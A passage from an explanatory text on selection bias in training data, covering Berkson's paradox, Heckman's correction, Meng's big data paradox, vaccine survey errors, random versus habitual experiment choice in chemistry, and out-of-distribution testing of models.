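A flexible model trained on plenty of rural cases may not need weights, since it can fit the two groups separately. Weights matter most when the model isn't flexible enough to fit both groups well, because training then fits the larger group better.

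### Selection on the answer

A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants one. Suppose its officers relied partly on unrecorded impressions from interviews with applicants. If those impressions were any good, the approved applicants will repay more often than rejected applicants with the same recorded income would have. A model trained on the approved loans will therefore overestimate how likely rejected applicants are to repay. Weighting the loans by income can't correct this, because approved and rejected applicants with the same income still differ in how likely they are to repay.

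Selection can also create an association between things that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 10% have kidney stones and 10% have pneumonia, independently of each other, and the hospital admits anyone with either. (The numbers are invented.)

| Condition | People in the town | Patients in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 100 |
| Kidney stones only | 900 | 900 |
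| Pneumonia only | 900 | 900 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 0 |

In the town, 10% of people have kidney stones, whether or not they have pneumonia. In the hospital, 10% of the patients with pneumonia have kidney stones, but all of the patients without pneumonia do, because they would not be there otherwise. A model trained on the hospital's records would predict kidney stones for every patient without pneumonia. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described this effect in 1946. It can arise whenever two things both influence whether a case is included in the data.

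Nobody can detect the mistake from the hospital's records without outside data, because the records would be the same however many people had neither condition. If 810 people had neither, people with pneumonia really would be less likely than others to have kidney stones (10% against 53%). If 81,000 had neither, people with pneumonia would be more likely to have them (10% against 1%). If the hospital examined a random 1% of the town's 8,100 people with neither condition, it would have 81 of them, and giving each a weight of 100 would restore the town's proportions.

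### Why the correction needs a causal account

The right correction therefore depends on how the cases arrived. James Heckman, an economist at the University of Chicago, worked out one for wages in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979). Economists wanted to know what women could earn, but they had wages only for women with jobs, and a woman who could earn little was more likely to stay at home. Heckman assumed that the wage y depends on features x, plus an unrecorded influence, and that whether a woman works depends on features z, plus another. If the two unrecorded influences follow a joint bell curve, the average wage among working women is

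E(y | x, S = 1) = βx + cλ(z).

Here βx is the average wage that all women with features x could earn. The term λ(z) is larger for women whose features make them less likely to work, and c measures how strongly the unrecorded influences vary together. Heckman's method first estimates each woman's chance of working from data on all women, employed or not. It then calculates λ and adds it to the wage model as an extra feature.

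In practice, the method works well only if z includes something that affects whether a woman works but not what she could earn. Economists have often used the number of young children she has. Whether children really have no effect on the wage an employer would offer is a question about the labour market that economists cannot settle from the wage records.

Elias Bareinboim, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl gave a general rule in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (2014). Their method starts from a causal diagram that includes S, with arrows into it from whatever affects inclusion. They proved that a team can recover p(y | x) from the selected data alone only if, according to the diagram, S and y are independent among cases with the same x. In the hospital example, an arrow runs directly from kidney stones to S, so nobody can recover the town's rates from the hospital's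 records alone.

Outside data may help. Suppose some further variable c, such as education, accounts for the whole connection between y and S, and a census shows how common each value of c is in the population. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c, S = 1) p(c | x),

where the sum runs over the values of c. The team takes the first factor from its own data and the second from the census. However, it can't simply include every variable it has, because adjusting for a common effect creates a false association just as selecting on one does. To tell which variables are safe, the team needs the diagram, and, as with the pneumonia records, different diagrams can fit the same data.

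### What a large biased sample is worth

Many teams hope that the size of a dataset will make up for how they collected it. Officials and statisticians had, in effect, asked the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng whether to trust a 5% random sample or a non-random dataset covering 80% of the population. Meng answered with a short piece of algebra in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018).

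Take a population of N people. Let G be the quantity of interest, for example 1 for someone who supports a candidate and 0 for anyone else. Let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for the rest, so that the average of R over the population is f, the fraction sampled. The average of G in the sample equals the population average of R × G, divided by f. The sample's error is therefore

mean(RG)/f − mean(G) = [mean(RG) − mean(R) mean(G)] / f.

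The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R, which takes only the values 0 and 1, is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of G, we get

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

This holds for every sample, however people collected it, provided that the recorded values are true.

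A simple random sample of m people from a large population has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting the two errors equal gives the size of the random sample that would do as well:

m = f / ((1 − f) ρ²).

Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in a large survey on the 2016 US election. With that ρ and an f of 1%, m is 0.0101/0.000025, or about 404. One per cent of eligible voters is about 2.3 million people, so their answers would give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 people chosen at random.

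A correlation of only 0.005 can come from behaviour that is hard to notice. If half of all voters support a candidate, it arises when 0.95% of the supporters and 1.05% of the others answer the survey. The sample then understates the candidate's support by 2.5 percentage points. The usual formula for 2.3 million answers gives a margin of error of 0.06 points, so the pollster would be almost certain of a wrong number. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies his method to a poll on the 2024 US presidential election, shows that when f and ρ are fixed, the number of standard errors by which a poll misses rises with the square root of the number of respondents.

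Random sampling protects a survey because it keeps ρ to around 1/√N, which is 0.00007 for 230 million eligible voters. The dataset covering 80% of the population is only as accurate as a random sample of 160,000 if ρ is 0.005, or of 1,600 if ρ is 0.05. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, cite Meng as showing that reliable inference requires more than half of the data, but his identity sets no such threshold. Half of the data is as accurate as a random sample of 1/ρ², which could be very large or very small. Pollsters get good results from a tiny fraction of the population if they draw it at random.

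The identity also applies to a model's error, since that is an average too. Let G be the model's squared error on each case. If the cases it handles badly are less likely to be in the dataset, the error measured on the dataset is too low by exactly the product above. Meng also stresses that ρ depends on the question, not just the dataset, since the same data can be good for estimating one quantity and useless for another.

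### Three surveys of vaccination

Researchers can seldom calculate ρ, because calculating it requires already knowing the true answer. Covid vaccination in the United States was an exception. In early 2021 several online surveys asked adults whether they had received a first dose, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count.

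| Survey | Respondents | How it reached them | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook's news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | Text messages and emails | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | Letters to home addresses, with tablets for people who had no internet | 4.2 points |

In April the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. It missed by about 17 points, which is the typical error for a random sample of nine people when half the population is vaccinated. The smallest survey's 95% confidence interval contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

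The Facebook survey did not weight its answers by education or race. Even after its other weights, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its sample, compared with 39% of US adults. Vaccination was more common among graduates, so this raised the estimate, but only by about 3 points, based on the vaccination rates that the Census survey found at each level of education. These figures come from March 2021, when the Facebook survey's state-level estimates were 16 points too high.

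The Census survey was weighted by education and race and matched the population on both, but it was still wrong by 14 points in May. The error therefore probably arose within the groups, where vaccinated people were more likely to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and schooling. For the error to reach 17 points when half of adults are vaccinated, vaccinated people must be about twice as likely as others to end up in the sample. The CDC's count also had errors, but Bradley and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they assumed it was off by 5% or 10%.

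*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, objects that no single number can measure a survey's fitness for every purpose. It argues that the correlation can rise without any change in who answers, and that for deciding where to send resources, the Facebook survey's effective sample was thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The survey's organisers had designed it for comparing places and times. Bradley and colleagues' results on these comparisons are mixed. In March the survey's ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), but by May the figure was 0.78, even though the survey's national error had grown. Tracking change over time was riskier, because the error changed from month to month.

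Surveys in India and Germany had similar problems. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two Indian surveys. The one with about 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, and the one with about 2,700 had an average error of 14%. The 14% error suggests that a small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys in Germany and found errors between −10.7 and +17.8 points, with a median absolute error of 9.8 points.

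### Patterns that any large dataset must contain

Coveney and Highfield rely on a different result when they argue that bigger datasets are not better. It comes from *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016). Cristian Calude, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, and Giuseppe Longo, a mathematician at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, wrote the paper to refute Anderson's claim that correlation is enough.

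The argument starts from theorems about unavoidable patterns. The string 01100110 has no three equal digits that are evenly spaced. Adding either a 0 or a 1 to the end creates such a triple, and all 512 strings of nine 0s and 1s contain one. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to any number of symbols and any length of pattern, provided the string is long enough. Ramsey's theorem is a similar result about relations between things. Among any six people, for example, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers.

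The digits can stand for records in a database, and "knowing one another" can stand for any rule an analyst uses to decide that records go together. Whatever length of pattern the analyst chooses, a large enough database must contain a regular pattern of that length, even if its numbers came from coin tosses. Calude and Longo define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They argue that most correlations are spurious because nearly all long strings are random, in the sense that no computer program can compress them much.

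Coveney and Highfield call this a central theoretical hurdle for AI. They conclude that more text and more parameters are not guaranteed to produce significantly better language models. Succi and Coveney go further, writing that Calude and Longo proved that the ratio of true to false correlations falls very steeply as the amount of data grows.

The theorems do not support so much, because the strings they require can be very long. The best general bound Calude and Longo give, by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, is a tower of five 2s with k + 9 on top, where k is the length of the pattern. They also mention a conjecture that 2 to the power k² is enough, which for a pattern of ten equal digits is still about 10³⁰. These are upper limits, and the true lengths may be far smaller, but other results show that the true lengths also grow quickly. For example, guaranteeing 32 equal digits at equal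 distances requires a string of more than 66 billion digits.

The guaranteed patterns are also small compared with the data. By the standard bounds for Ramsey's theorem, a million records must contain a group of 12 in which every pair has the same relation, but they need not contain such a group of 40. A real association, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, shows up across a whole database. Ordinary statistical tests are designed to keep analysts from mistaking a pattern in 12 records out of a million for a law of nature.

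Calude and Longo's claim about "most" correlations has another weakness. They count every possible string equally, much as Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem weights every possible world equally, but people don't collect databases by drawing strings at random. Calude and Longo report that good compression programs shorten files by 13.6% on average, and they calculate that a random string of 2,048 digits has less than a 1 in 10⁸² chance of shrinking that much. Ordinary files are evidently nothing like random strings.

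One can also measure how much pattern is unavoidable and look for patterns beyond that amount. Pawliuk and Waddell (2017), in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, used a theorem from 1959 to do this. By this theorem, if every pair in a large group is either alike or unlike, at least about a quarter of all trios must be uniform, meaning that their three pairs are all alike or all unlike. Labelling each pair at random, with both labels equally likely, also gives a quarter on average. They compared the voting records of the 435 members of the US House of Representatives in 1984 and varied how similar two records had to be to count as alike. The share of uniform trios never fell below 46% among Republicans or 40% among Democrats, both well above the minimum.

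For the whole House, the lowest share was 27%, which looks almost random. But a House split into two equal parties, with everyone voting with their own party, would also score 25%, because only trios from a single party would be uniform. An analyst who didn't know about parties could therefore mistake strict party-line voting for noise. This gives some support to Coveney and Highfield's wider view that one needs to know the system to read its patterns, even though the theorem doesn't show that more data make matters worse.

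### What a held-out test can catch

Most accidental patterns disappear when tested on new cases. The thousand unrelated variables mentioned earlier gave about 25,000 false correlations at a 5% error rate. Only about 1,250 of these would pass the same test on a fresh set of cases, and about 60 of those would also pass on a third. A strong, real correlation would pass every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* lists a related practice, cross-validation, among the common precautions against mistaking accidents for patterns. In cross-validation, analysts divide their data into parts and compare how the same method does on each. Calude and Longo do not discuss how many spurious correlations would survive such a check.

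Splitting the data does not expose selection bias. If an analyst randomly divides the hospital's 1,900 patients into two halves, everyone without pneumonia in either half has kidney stones. Two halves of the Facebook survey's respondents would have given nearly the same overestimate. These patterns are really in the data and recur in every new batch from the same source, so a large sample can do the harm Meng describes without any pattern arising by chance.

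### When more data helps

More cases of the same kind reduce random error, which is the main problem when a dataset is small and fairly chosen, but they do little to correct selection bias. Suppose the pollster in the example above contacts twice as many people and twice as many respond, 1.9% of the candidate's supporters and 2.1% of the others. The estimate is still 2.5 points too low. In Meng's identity, f has doubled, which by itself would reduce the error, but ρ has risen from 0.005 to 0.007 and cancels the gain. It is therefore a mistake to treat ρ as constant as the dataset grows.

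New data can reduce bias when they cover groups that were missing. If the clinic had only town patients, it would estimate the region's rate of illness at 10% instead of 20%, and adding a million more townspeople would not change that. Adding a hundred randomly chosen rural patients, weighted to represent their half of the region, would remove the bias and leave a typical error of about 2.3 percentage points. Recording more about each case can also help. If the bank's officers had written down their impressions, the bank could have corrected for the effect of those impressions on selection wherever it had approved at least some applicants of each kind. Meng advises analysts who combine sources to give small, high-quality datasets much more weight than they would get based on size alone.

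Coverage becomes harder as the number of relevant variables grows, and Calude and Longo have a better argument here than their theorem about patterns. If 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns and every second a randomly chosen ball switches urns, all the balls will eventually be back in the first urn, but on average this takes about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or roughly 3 trillion times the age of the universe. Someone who wants to predict a system from a past case that matches it in every respect may have to wait about as long for a match. But a partial match is enough if only a few variables matter, so Calude and Longo go too far when they conclude that nobody can reliably predict by analogy with the past. One still has to find out which variables matter.

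Structural understanding can supply that knowledge, as Coveney and Highfield would expect, but random sampling often works without it. With a good list of addresses and a way to reach people who had no internet, the Axios-Ipsos survey covered education, politics and traits that nobody had thought to record in roughly the right proportions, without needing a theory of why people get vaccinated. Random sampling is weakest on rare cases. A random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing a one-in-10,000 case entirely, and when each case requires a laboratory experiment, a team can't just draw a million more.

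## Collecting experimental data: human, random and theory-guided choice

Surveys and hospital records cover cases that already exist, but a laboratory team creates each case by deciding what to mix, how hot to make it and how long to heat it. The team can make those decisions from habit, by chance, or from a theory of how the reaction works. Much of the chemical data used to train models comes from experiments that chemists chose by habit, and a group at Haverford College tested what difference that makes.

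### Popular ingredients

Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied crystals in which metal and oxygen atoms form a framework around amines, small organic molecules related to ammonia. Chemists make these crystals by heating the ingredients with water in a sealed vessel. Different amines produce different frameworks, so chemists looking for new materials have good reason to try many.

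Chemists had mostly tried a few amines. Journals require them to deposit crystal structures in the Cambridge Structural Database, which held 5,010 structures of this kind, made with 415 different amines. Seventy of those amines, or 17%, appeared in 79% of the structures. That is an average of about 56 structures for each popular amine and three for each of the others. The group's own notebooks showed a similar habit. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions to make vanadium borates, a related family of crystals, nearly all at pH 8, the value given in the first published report.

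A popular choice can be a good one. Protein chemists add polyethylene glycol to help proteins crystallise, and it appears in 36% of the entries in the main database of protein structures. Its success rate is 59%, so if anything they use it too little. Jia and colleagues therefore had to rule out the possibility that certain amines were popular for good reasons.

Technical difficulty was unlikely to explain the chemists' choices, because chemists had been running such reactions for over 50 years and none of the choices strained the equipment. The search for useful products did not explain them either, since varied properties come from varied structures. To rule out cost and availability, the team picked 55 amines that major suppliers sold in 5-gram quantities at similar prices. Of these, 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 did not appear in the database.

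That left the possibility that popular amines form crystals more readily. For each of the 55 amines, a computer generated about ten random recipes, varying the pH and the amount of amine and keeping everything else fixed. Students ran 548 of these reactions and graded the results from 1 (no solid) to 4 (a crystal large enough for X-ray analysis), without knowing which amines were popular. At least one reaction received the top grade for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the other 28 (75%).

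Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and with so few amines the experiment could have missed a modest advantage in either direction. Given the reported margins of error, popular amines might still be up to about 12 percentage points better. Even that would hardly explain why chemists have published 18 times as many structures per popular amine. The experiment doesn't show which human habit was responsible. Chemists may copy one another, remember what worked before, or like symmetrical molecules.

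### Training on human and random choices

The team then trained models to predict whether a reaction would get the top grade. One training set had 467 reactions that people had chosen, and the other had 370 of the random ones. Both covered the same 37 amines, so they differed mainly in reaction conditions. To test the models, the team ran 110 new reactions, using ten random recipes for each of 11 amines that were in neither training set. Forty-one of the new reactions succeeded.

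| Result on the 110 test reactions | Trained on 467 human-chosen reactions | Trained on 370 random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Successes found | 19 of 41 (46%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Failures mistaken for successes | 12 of 69 | 17 of 69 |

AUC, the "area under the curve", is the chance that a model gives a randomly picked success a higher score than a randomly picked failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because 69 of the 110 reactions failed, a model that always predicted failure would have had an accuracy of 63%. The model trained on human choices was only slightly more accurate.

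This is probably because the human-chosen reactions covered few conditions. Nearly all were run at pH 8, so they contained little information about the effect of pH, and weighting the data could not supply the missing cases. The random reactions produced crystals over a wide range of pH, though more often at higher values.

Chemists also tend to change one variable at a time, which makes it easy to see what caused a difference. Suppose a reaction has ten variables with ten possible values each. Starting from one recipe, a chemist can try every value of every variable in 91 reactions, but at least nine of the ten variables will keep their starting values in each reaction. If crystals form only when two variables change together, the chemist will never find them this way. Choosing the 91 reactions at random would vary all ten variables at once.

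The comparison is limited to one family of reactions, and the numbers are small. The test recipes were also random, so they resembled the random training set more than the human one. A model trained on the human data might have done better if tested on the reactions that chemists would have tried next.

The size of the advantage also depends on the learning method. Jia and colleagues tried seven methods on each training set and reported the one that scored best on the test reactions. For both sets this was a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts a reaction's outcome from the most similar reactions in the training data. The human-data model used two neighbours and the random-data model five. Their supplement shows that when both models used two neighbours, accuracy was 69% with human-chosen data and 71% with random data, and both models found 19 successes. Human-chosen data gave better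 accuracy with three of the seven methods.

A follow-up experiment showed more clearly how the two models differed. The team generated 10,000 possible recipes for each of the 11 test amines, then ran 100 reactions for which only one model predicted success. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the human-data model did better, with 16 of 20 predictions correct against 12 of 20. For six other amines, only the random-data model made such predictions. Of the 60 tested, 26 were correct, including at least one for each amine. The human-data model was reliable when it predicted success, but it overlooked many possibilities. That is a serious fault in exploratory chemistry, where one good crystal is enough to identify a new material.

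Jia and colleagues recommend choosing experiments in three steps:

1. List all the experimental options.
2. Give each choice a probability distribution that leaves out whatever is physically impossible or impractical.
3. Draw experiments at random from those distributions.

The second step uses physical knowledge. The team kept the pH below 8.5 because in basic solutions amines do not pick up the necessary hydrogen ions, and it limited the amount of amine to what would dissolve. It also made values close to the published recipe most likely. Setting these limits on the random choices took only rough knowledge of the chemistry and no equation for how the crystals form.

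This result can be awkward for Coveney and Highfield, who want theory to guide data collection, because random choice did better than experts. But the experts were following habit, and nobody in the study chose reactions from a theory, so the study doesn't show whether theory would have done better than random choice. Joshua Schrier and Alexander Norquist, who conceived the project, do not claim that random choice is the best method. In *Rolling the dice again*, they call it "merely" better than relying on humans.

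### Failed reactions and published recipes

Chemists rarely publish failed reactions. A model trained only on successful ones can fit the data perfectly by always predicting success, so it can't learn which conditions lead to failure. The same laboratory had worked on this problem earlier, in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (Raccuglia and colleagues, 2016). According to Coveney and colleagues, the researchers trained a model on about 4,000 attempts to make vanadium selenite crystals, including "dark reactions", the failures that usually stay in notebooks. The conditions the model selected then produced crystals more reliably than those the researchers chose themselves.

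Coveney and colleagues object that it was unclear how the model reached its predictions, much as with the cement predictor. Recording failures also doesn't fully solve the problem, since the 467 human-chosen reactions in the later study included failures and still covered too narrow a range of conditions.

Published recipes have both faults. Wenhao Sun, a materials scientist at the University of Michigan, worked from 2016 to 2019 on a project that used software to extract recipes from millions of journal articles. The project collected 31,782 recipes for heating powders together and 35,675 for reactions in solution. In *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, Sun and David (2024) explain why they doubt that models trained on these recipes can offer much guidance on how to make new materials.

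The recipes are numerous but concentrated on a narrow range of materials. In the solution recipes, 170 combinations of elements, 7% of the total, account for 80% of the recipes. Oxides make up 91.5% of the powder recipes, and only 72 of the 532 known combinations of two metals with sulphur have a recipe. Many descriptions are also incomplete. When the project team checked 100 paragraphs about powder reactions, 30 did not give a full set of starting materials and products.

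Chemists keep to a familiar recipe even for a famous material, the superconductor yttrium barium copper oxide. Barium carbonate appears in 80% of its recipes and needs many hours of baking, with pauses for regrinding. Sun and colleagues found that barium peroxide produces the superconductor in 25 minutes. Chemists have a reason to avoid the peroxide, because it slowly turns into carbonate in air, which makes it hard to measure out accurately. But a model trained on the recipes would recommend the carbonate only because it is common.

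In this collection, the published recipe is a proxy for the best one. Models trained on the collection predicted reaction temperatures to within 100 °C of the published value about half the time, but this measures how well they match chemists' choices, which may not be the best ones. For example, a model that correctly predicts a reaction time of 24 hours may have learned only that chemists often leave reactions in the oven overnight.

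Sun and David learned more from the unusual recipes than from the typical ones. In one, a group made an oxide of strontium, iron and molybdenum by combining the strontium and iron first. This step used only a quarter of the energy that drives the reaction, and the final step then took two hours. If a chemist mixes all three ingredients at once, the strontium and molybdenum combine first and use up 93% of that energy, so the last step is slow and the product impure.

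The example suggested that powders react in pairs, where their grains touch, and that a chemist should choose ingredients that leave most of the energy for the last step. Sun's collaborators used a robotic laboratory to make 35 known oxides by both the standard method and one based on this idea, and the new method often worked better. The idea is less reliable for sulphides and for compounds made only of metals.

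Sun and David conclude that it is premature to apply machine learning before someone has proposed a physical model. Their own case supports this only in part. They needed a chemist's knowledge to recognise the pattern, but they also needed the data. They found the mechanism in a large, haphazard dataset that nobody had collected with it in mind, and used the same dataset to find 20 more examples.

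### Forces near equilibrium

To simulate a material, researchers need to know the force on each atom. They can calculate it with density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics, but this is too slow for large simulations. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a fast substitute trained on such calculations. It predicts the energy E of an arrangement of atoms, and the slope of the energy gives the force on atom i:

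Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the atom's position. "Universal" potentials are meant to work for nearly all elements.

The first universal potentials were trained mostly on the Materials Project, a database of computed materials. Its calculations move the atoms step by step until the energy reaches a minimum, where the forces vanish. This is a sensible way to find stable structures, which was the database's purpose, but the resulting training data contain mostly small forces, just as the pendulum's designer had timed only small swings.

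In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three of these potentials on arrangements far from the energy minimum. Across 1,000 compounds heated in simulation, all three underestimated the forces in more than 90% of cases. The researchers call this systematic softening, because the simulated material behaves as if the bonds between its atoms were too weak. Near a minimum, the energy rises roughly as ½kx² when an atom moves a distance x, and the force pulling it back is kx, so if the model's k is 14% too small, every force there is also 14% too small.

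Such errors can have large effects. An ion moving through a crystal, as in a battery, has to cross energy barriers. The best of the three potentials misjudged these barriers for magnesium ions by 0.30 electronvolts on average, usually underestimating them. The crossing rate depends exponentially on the barrier's height, so at room temperature, underestimating a barrier by 0.3 electronvolts makes the predicted rate about 100,000 times too high.

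Softening shrinks the predicted forces by a similar proportion, so multiplying them all by one constant corrects much of it. Deng and colleagues estimated that constant for a lithium compound from a single high-energy arrangement of atoms. The correction raised the fitted ratio of predicted to true forces from 0.86 to 0.97, but it reduced the average force error by only 13%, so most of that error had other causes. Retraining the whole model on ten arrangements reduced the error by about a third.

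Newer datasets address the problem in the training data itself. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from Meta with calculated energies and forces for 118 million structures. To generate structures, the team shifted atoms by random amounts and ran short simulations at up to 3,000 kelvin. They kept the structures close enough to equilibrium that they remained physical and the calculations didn't fail, so this too was random choice within physical limits. Potentials trained on the data showed little or no softening, but some softening returned when the team trained them further on the older kind of data to match the settings of a standard benchmark.

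Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. The MatPES dataset has about 400,000 structures, roughly a quarter as many as the Materials Project set used to train two of Deng's three potentials. Yet *MP-ALOE* (2025) reports that a potential trained only on MatPES seems to overcome the softening, as does one trained only on the dataset the paper introduces.

Near-equilibrium data encourage softening, but a more capable model can avoid much of it. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained potentials of several sizes on a combined set of 113 million structures that includes OMat24. On high-energy states, the smallest potential of one design predicted forces averaging 86% of the true ones, and the largest 98%. A large potential of the same design reached 97% when trained only on Materials Project data. *MatRIS* (2026),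 which introduces another potential, also credits its design with limiting the softening.

By late 2026, softening was a much smaller problem, but training data still covered structures unevenly. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) notes that near-equilibrium structures still dominate most training sets, and that tests based on relaxing structures at ordinary pressure cover only a small part of the range. In *Understanding compression-extension error asymmetry in universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Du, Lv and colleagues (2026) compressed and stretched more than 3,000 simulated materials by up to 10%. All eleven potentials they tested made larger force errors under compression than under stretching, and the compressed structures were also less like those in public training sets.

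Compression also produces larger forces, which leave room for larger errors, so unfamiliarity is only part of the explanation. In one of the two collections of materials, the errors under compression were smaller as a share of the true force. Some potentials also predict well outside their training data. Barroso-Luque and colleagues report that models trained on OMat24, which contains only defect-free bulk crystals, have successfully predicted properties of defects and of boundaries between crystal grains. This supports the view that broad data is enough, at least when a computer can generate millions of examples.

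### Choosing the most useful experiment

Laboratory experiments cost far more than simulated ones, so a team has more reason to choose each one carefully. Coveney and colleagues report that Edward Dougherty has ranked experiments on gene networks by how much they would reduce the uncertainty that matters for designing a drug. Limiting the ranking to that uncertainty is important because an experiment can be very informative about something irrelevant to the goal.

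Suppose a chemist must choose between two recipes. If ingredient A reacts first with B, recipe 1 yields 90% and recipe 2 yields 30%. If A reacts first with C, the yields are reversed. The chemist thinks both are equally likely, so either recipe has an expected yield of 60%. An experiment that shows which pair reacts first raises the expected yield to 90%, because the chemist can then pick the right recipe. Suppose the reaction also produces a harmless by-product, which could take any of eight equally likely forms. An experiment that identifies the form would provide three times as much information, in bits, but the chemist would choose the same recipe whatever the result.

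In general, the value of experiment a is

V(a) = E[max E(U | r, y)] − max E(U | r),

where r is the recipe, U is the yield and y is the result of the experiment. Each maximum is over the recipes, and the outer average is over the results the chemist expects. In the example, V is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points for the first experiment and zero for the second. A team would then subtract the cost of the experiment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a related rule for robotic laboratories, which adds up the expected usefulness of the result and the information gained, and subtracts cost and risk. Somebody has to decide how much weight each of these gets.

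The goal may also be to build a good model rather than find a good recipe. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best result, from active learning, which picks the examples that will improve the model most. Optimisation concentrates the data around the best results, so a model trained on that data may predict other results poorly.

*A Bayesian active learning platform for scalable combination drug screens* (Tosh et al., 2025) introduced BATCHIE, an active learning program that chooses each batch of experiments based on the results of earlier ones. Tosh and colleagues used it to test combinations of 206 drugs on childhood cancer cells. After 4% of the 1.4 million possible experiments, its model could predict the effects of untested combinations, and further experiments confirmed several promising ones. BATCHIE chose the experiments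 using a general statistical model that doesn't represent how the drugs work. The 4% figure compares BATCHIE with testing every combination, so it doesn't show how well a random 4% would have done.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a review of laboratories where algorithms choose the experiments and machines carry them out, makes that comparison. Its acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method, such as random choice, needs to reach a target, divided by the number the guided method needs. The median in published studies was 6. The typical advantage may be smaller, since researchers have little incentive to publish a comparison in which their algorithm did worse.

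Guidance can save more experiments when successes are rarer. If a fraction p of the possible experiments would succeed, random choice needs 1/p experiments on average to find a success. In the Haverford test, 41 of 110 random reactions worked, so random choice needed fewer than three experiments per success on average, and a cleverer method could save little. If one recipe in 10,000 works, random choice needs 10,000 experiments on average, and even a rough theory that rules out nine-tenths of the failures saves about 9,000 of them.

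Using a mechanism can improve on general statistical guidance. Sun and David report that ARROWS3, a program that picks ingredients using their idea about pairs of powders, found good recipes more efficiently than methods that use no physics. But that idea is unreliable for sulphides, and a theory that is wrong for the material at hand can lead a team away from the experiments that would expose the mistake. The value formula doesn't prevent this, because it averages only over results the team already considers possible. Random experiments may produce results outside that range.

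Random data are also easier to reuse. The Materials Project's calculations suited their original goal of finding stable structures, and became a biased sample only when people used them to train models to predict forces. A team that expects to ask new questions of its data can keep part of its budget for random experiments across the feasible range. Barroso-Luque and colleagues, who worked with 118 million structures, say it remains unclear how active learning, a form of guided choice, compares with random sampling at that scale.

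## Testing whether a model has learned the system or only the sample

However a team gathered its data, it still has to check whether the finished model works on the cases that matter. Nearly every team starts with a held-out test, which is good at catching overfitting, where a model fits quirks of its training examples that don't recur in new ones.

But the held-out examples share the selection bias of the rest, as the two halves of the hospital's records did. Let ℓ be the model's error on a case, and let S = 1 again mark the cases that entered the dataset. The average error over all the cases the team cares about is

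E[ℓ] = p(S = 1) E[ℓ | S = 1] + p(S = 0) E[ℓ | S = 0].

A held-out test estimates E[ℓ | S = 1], the average error on the kinds of case included in the sample, but gives no information about E[ℓ | S = 0], the average error on the kinds left out. In the pendulum example, a held-out test could never show an error above 0.004 seconds. If half of all swings in actual use start at 90 degrees, the true average error is about 0.18 seconds, 45 times as large.

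Stronger tests change something that a random split keeps the same. A team can test the model on cases from elsewhere, remove test cases that closely resemble training cases, alter the inputs, or give the model a new task.

### Schizophrenia patients in other trials

Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia much more than others, and psychiatrists would like to know in advance whom the drugs will help. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tried to predict this using data from five clinical trials with 1,513 patients. The trials were unusually well suited to this because one company had funded them all, and they used the same symptom scale and kept similar records. The model used 217 variables for each patient, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and whether the patient got a drug or a placebo.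 It predicted whether the patient would be in remission four weeks later.

The researchers scored the model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of remissions and non-remissions it predicted correctly. Only 34% of the patients went into remission, so a model that always predicted non-remission would be right 66% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

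| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Results clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

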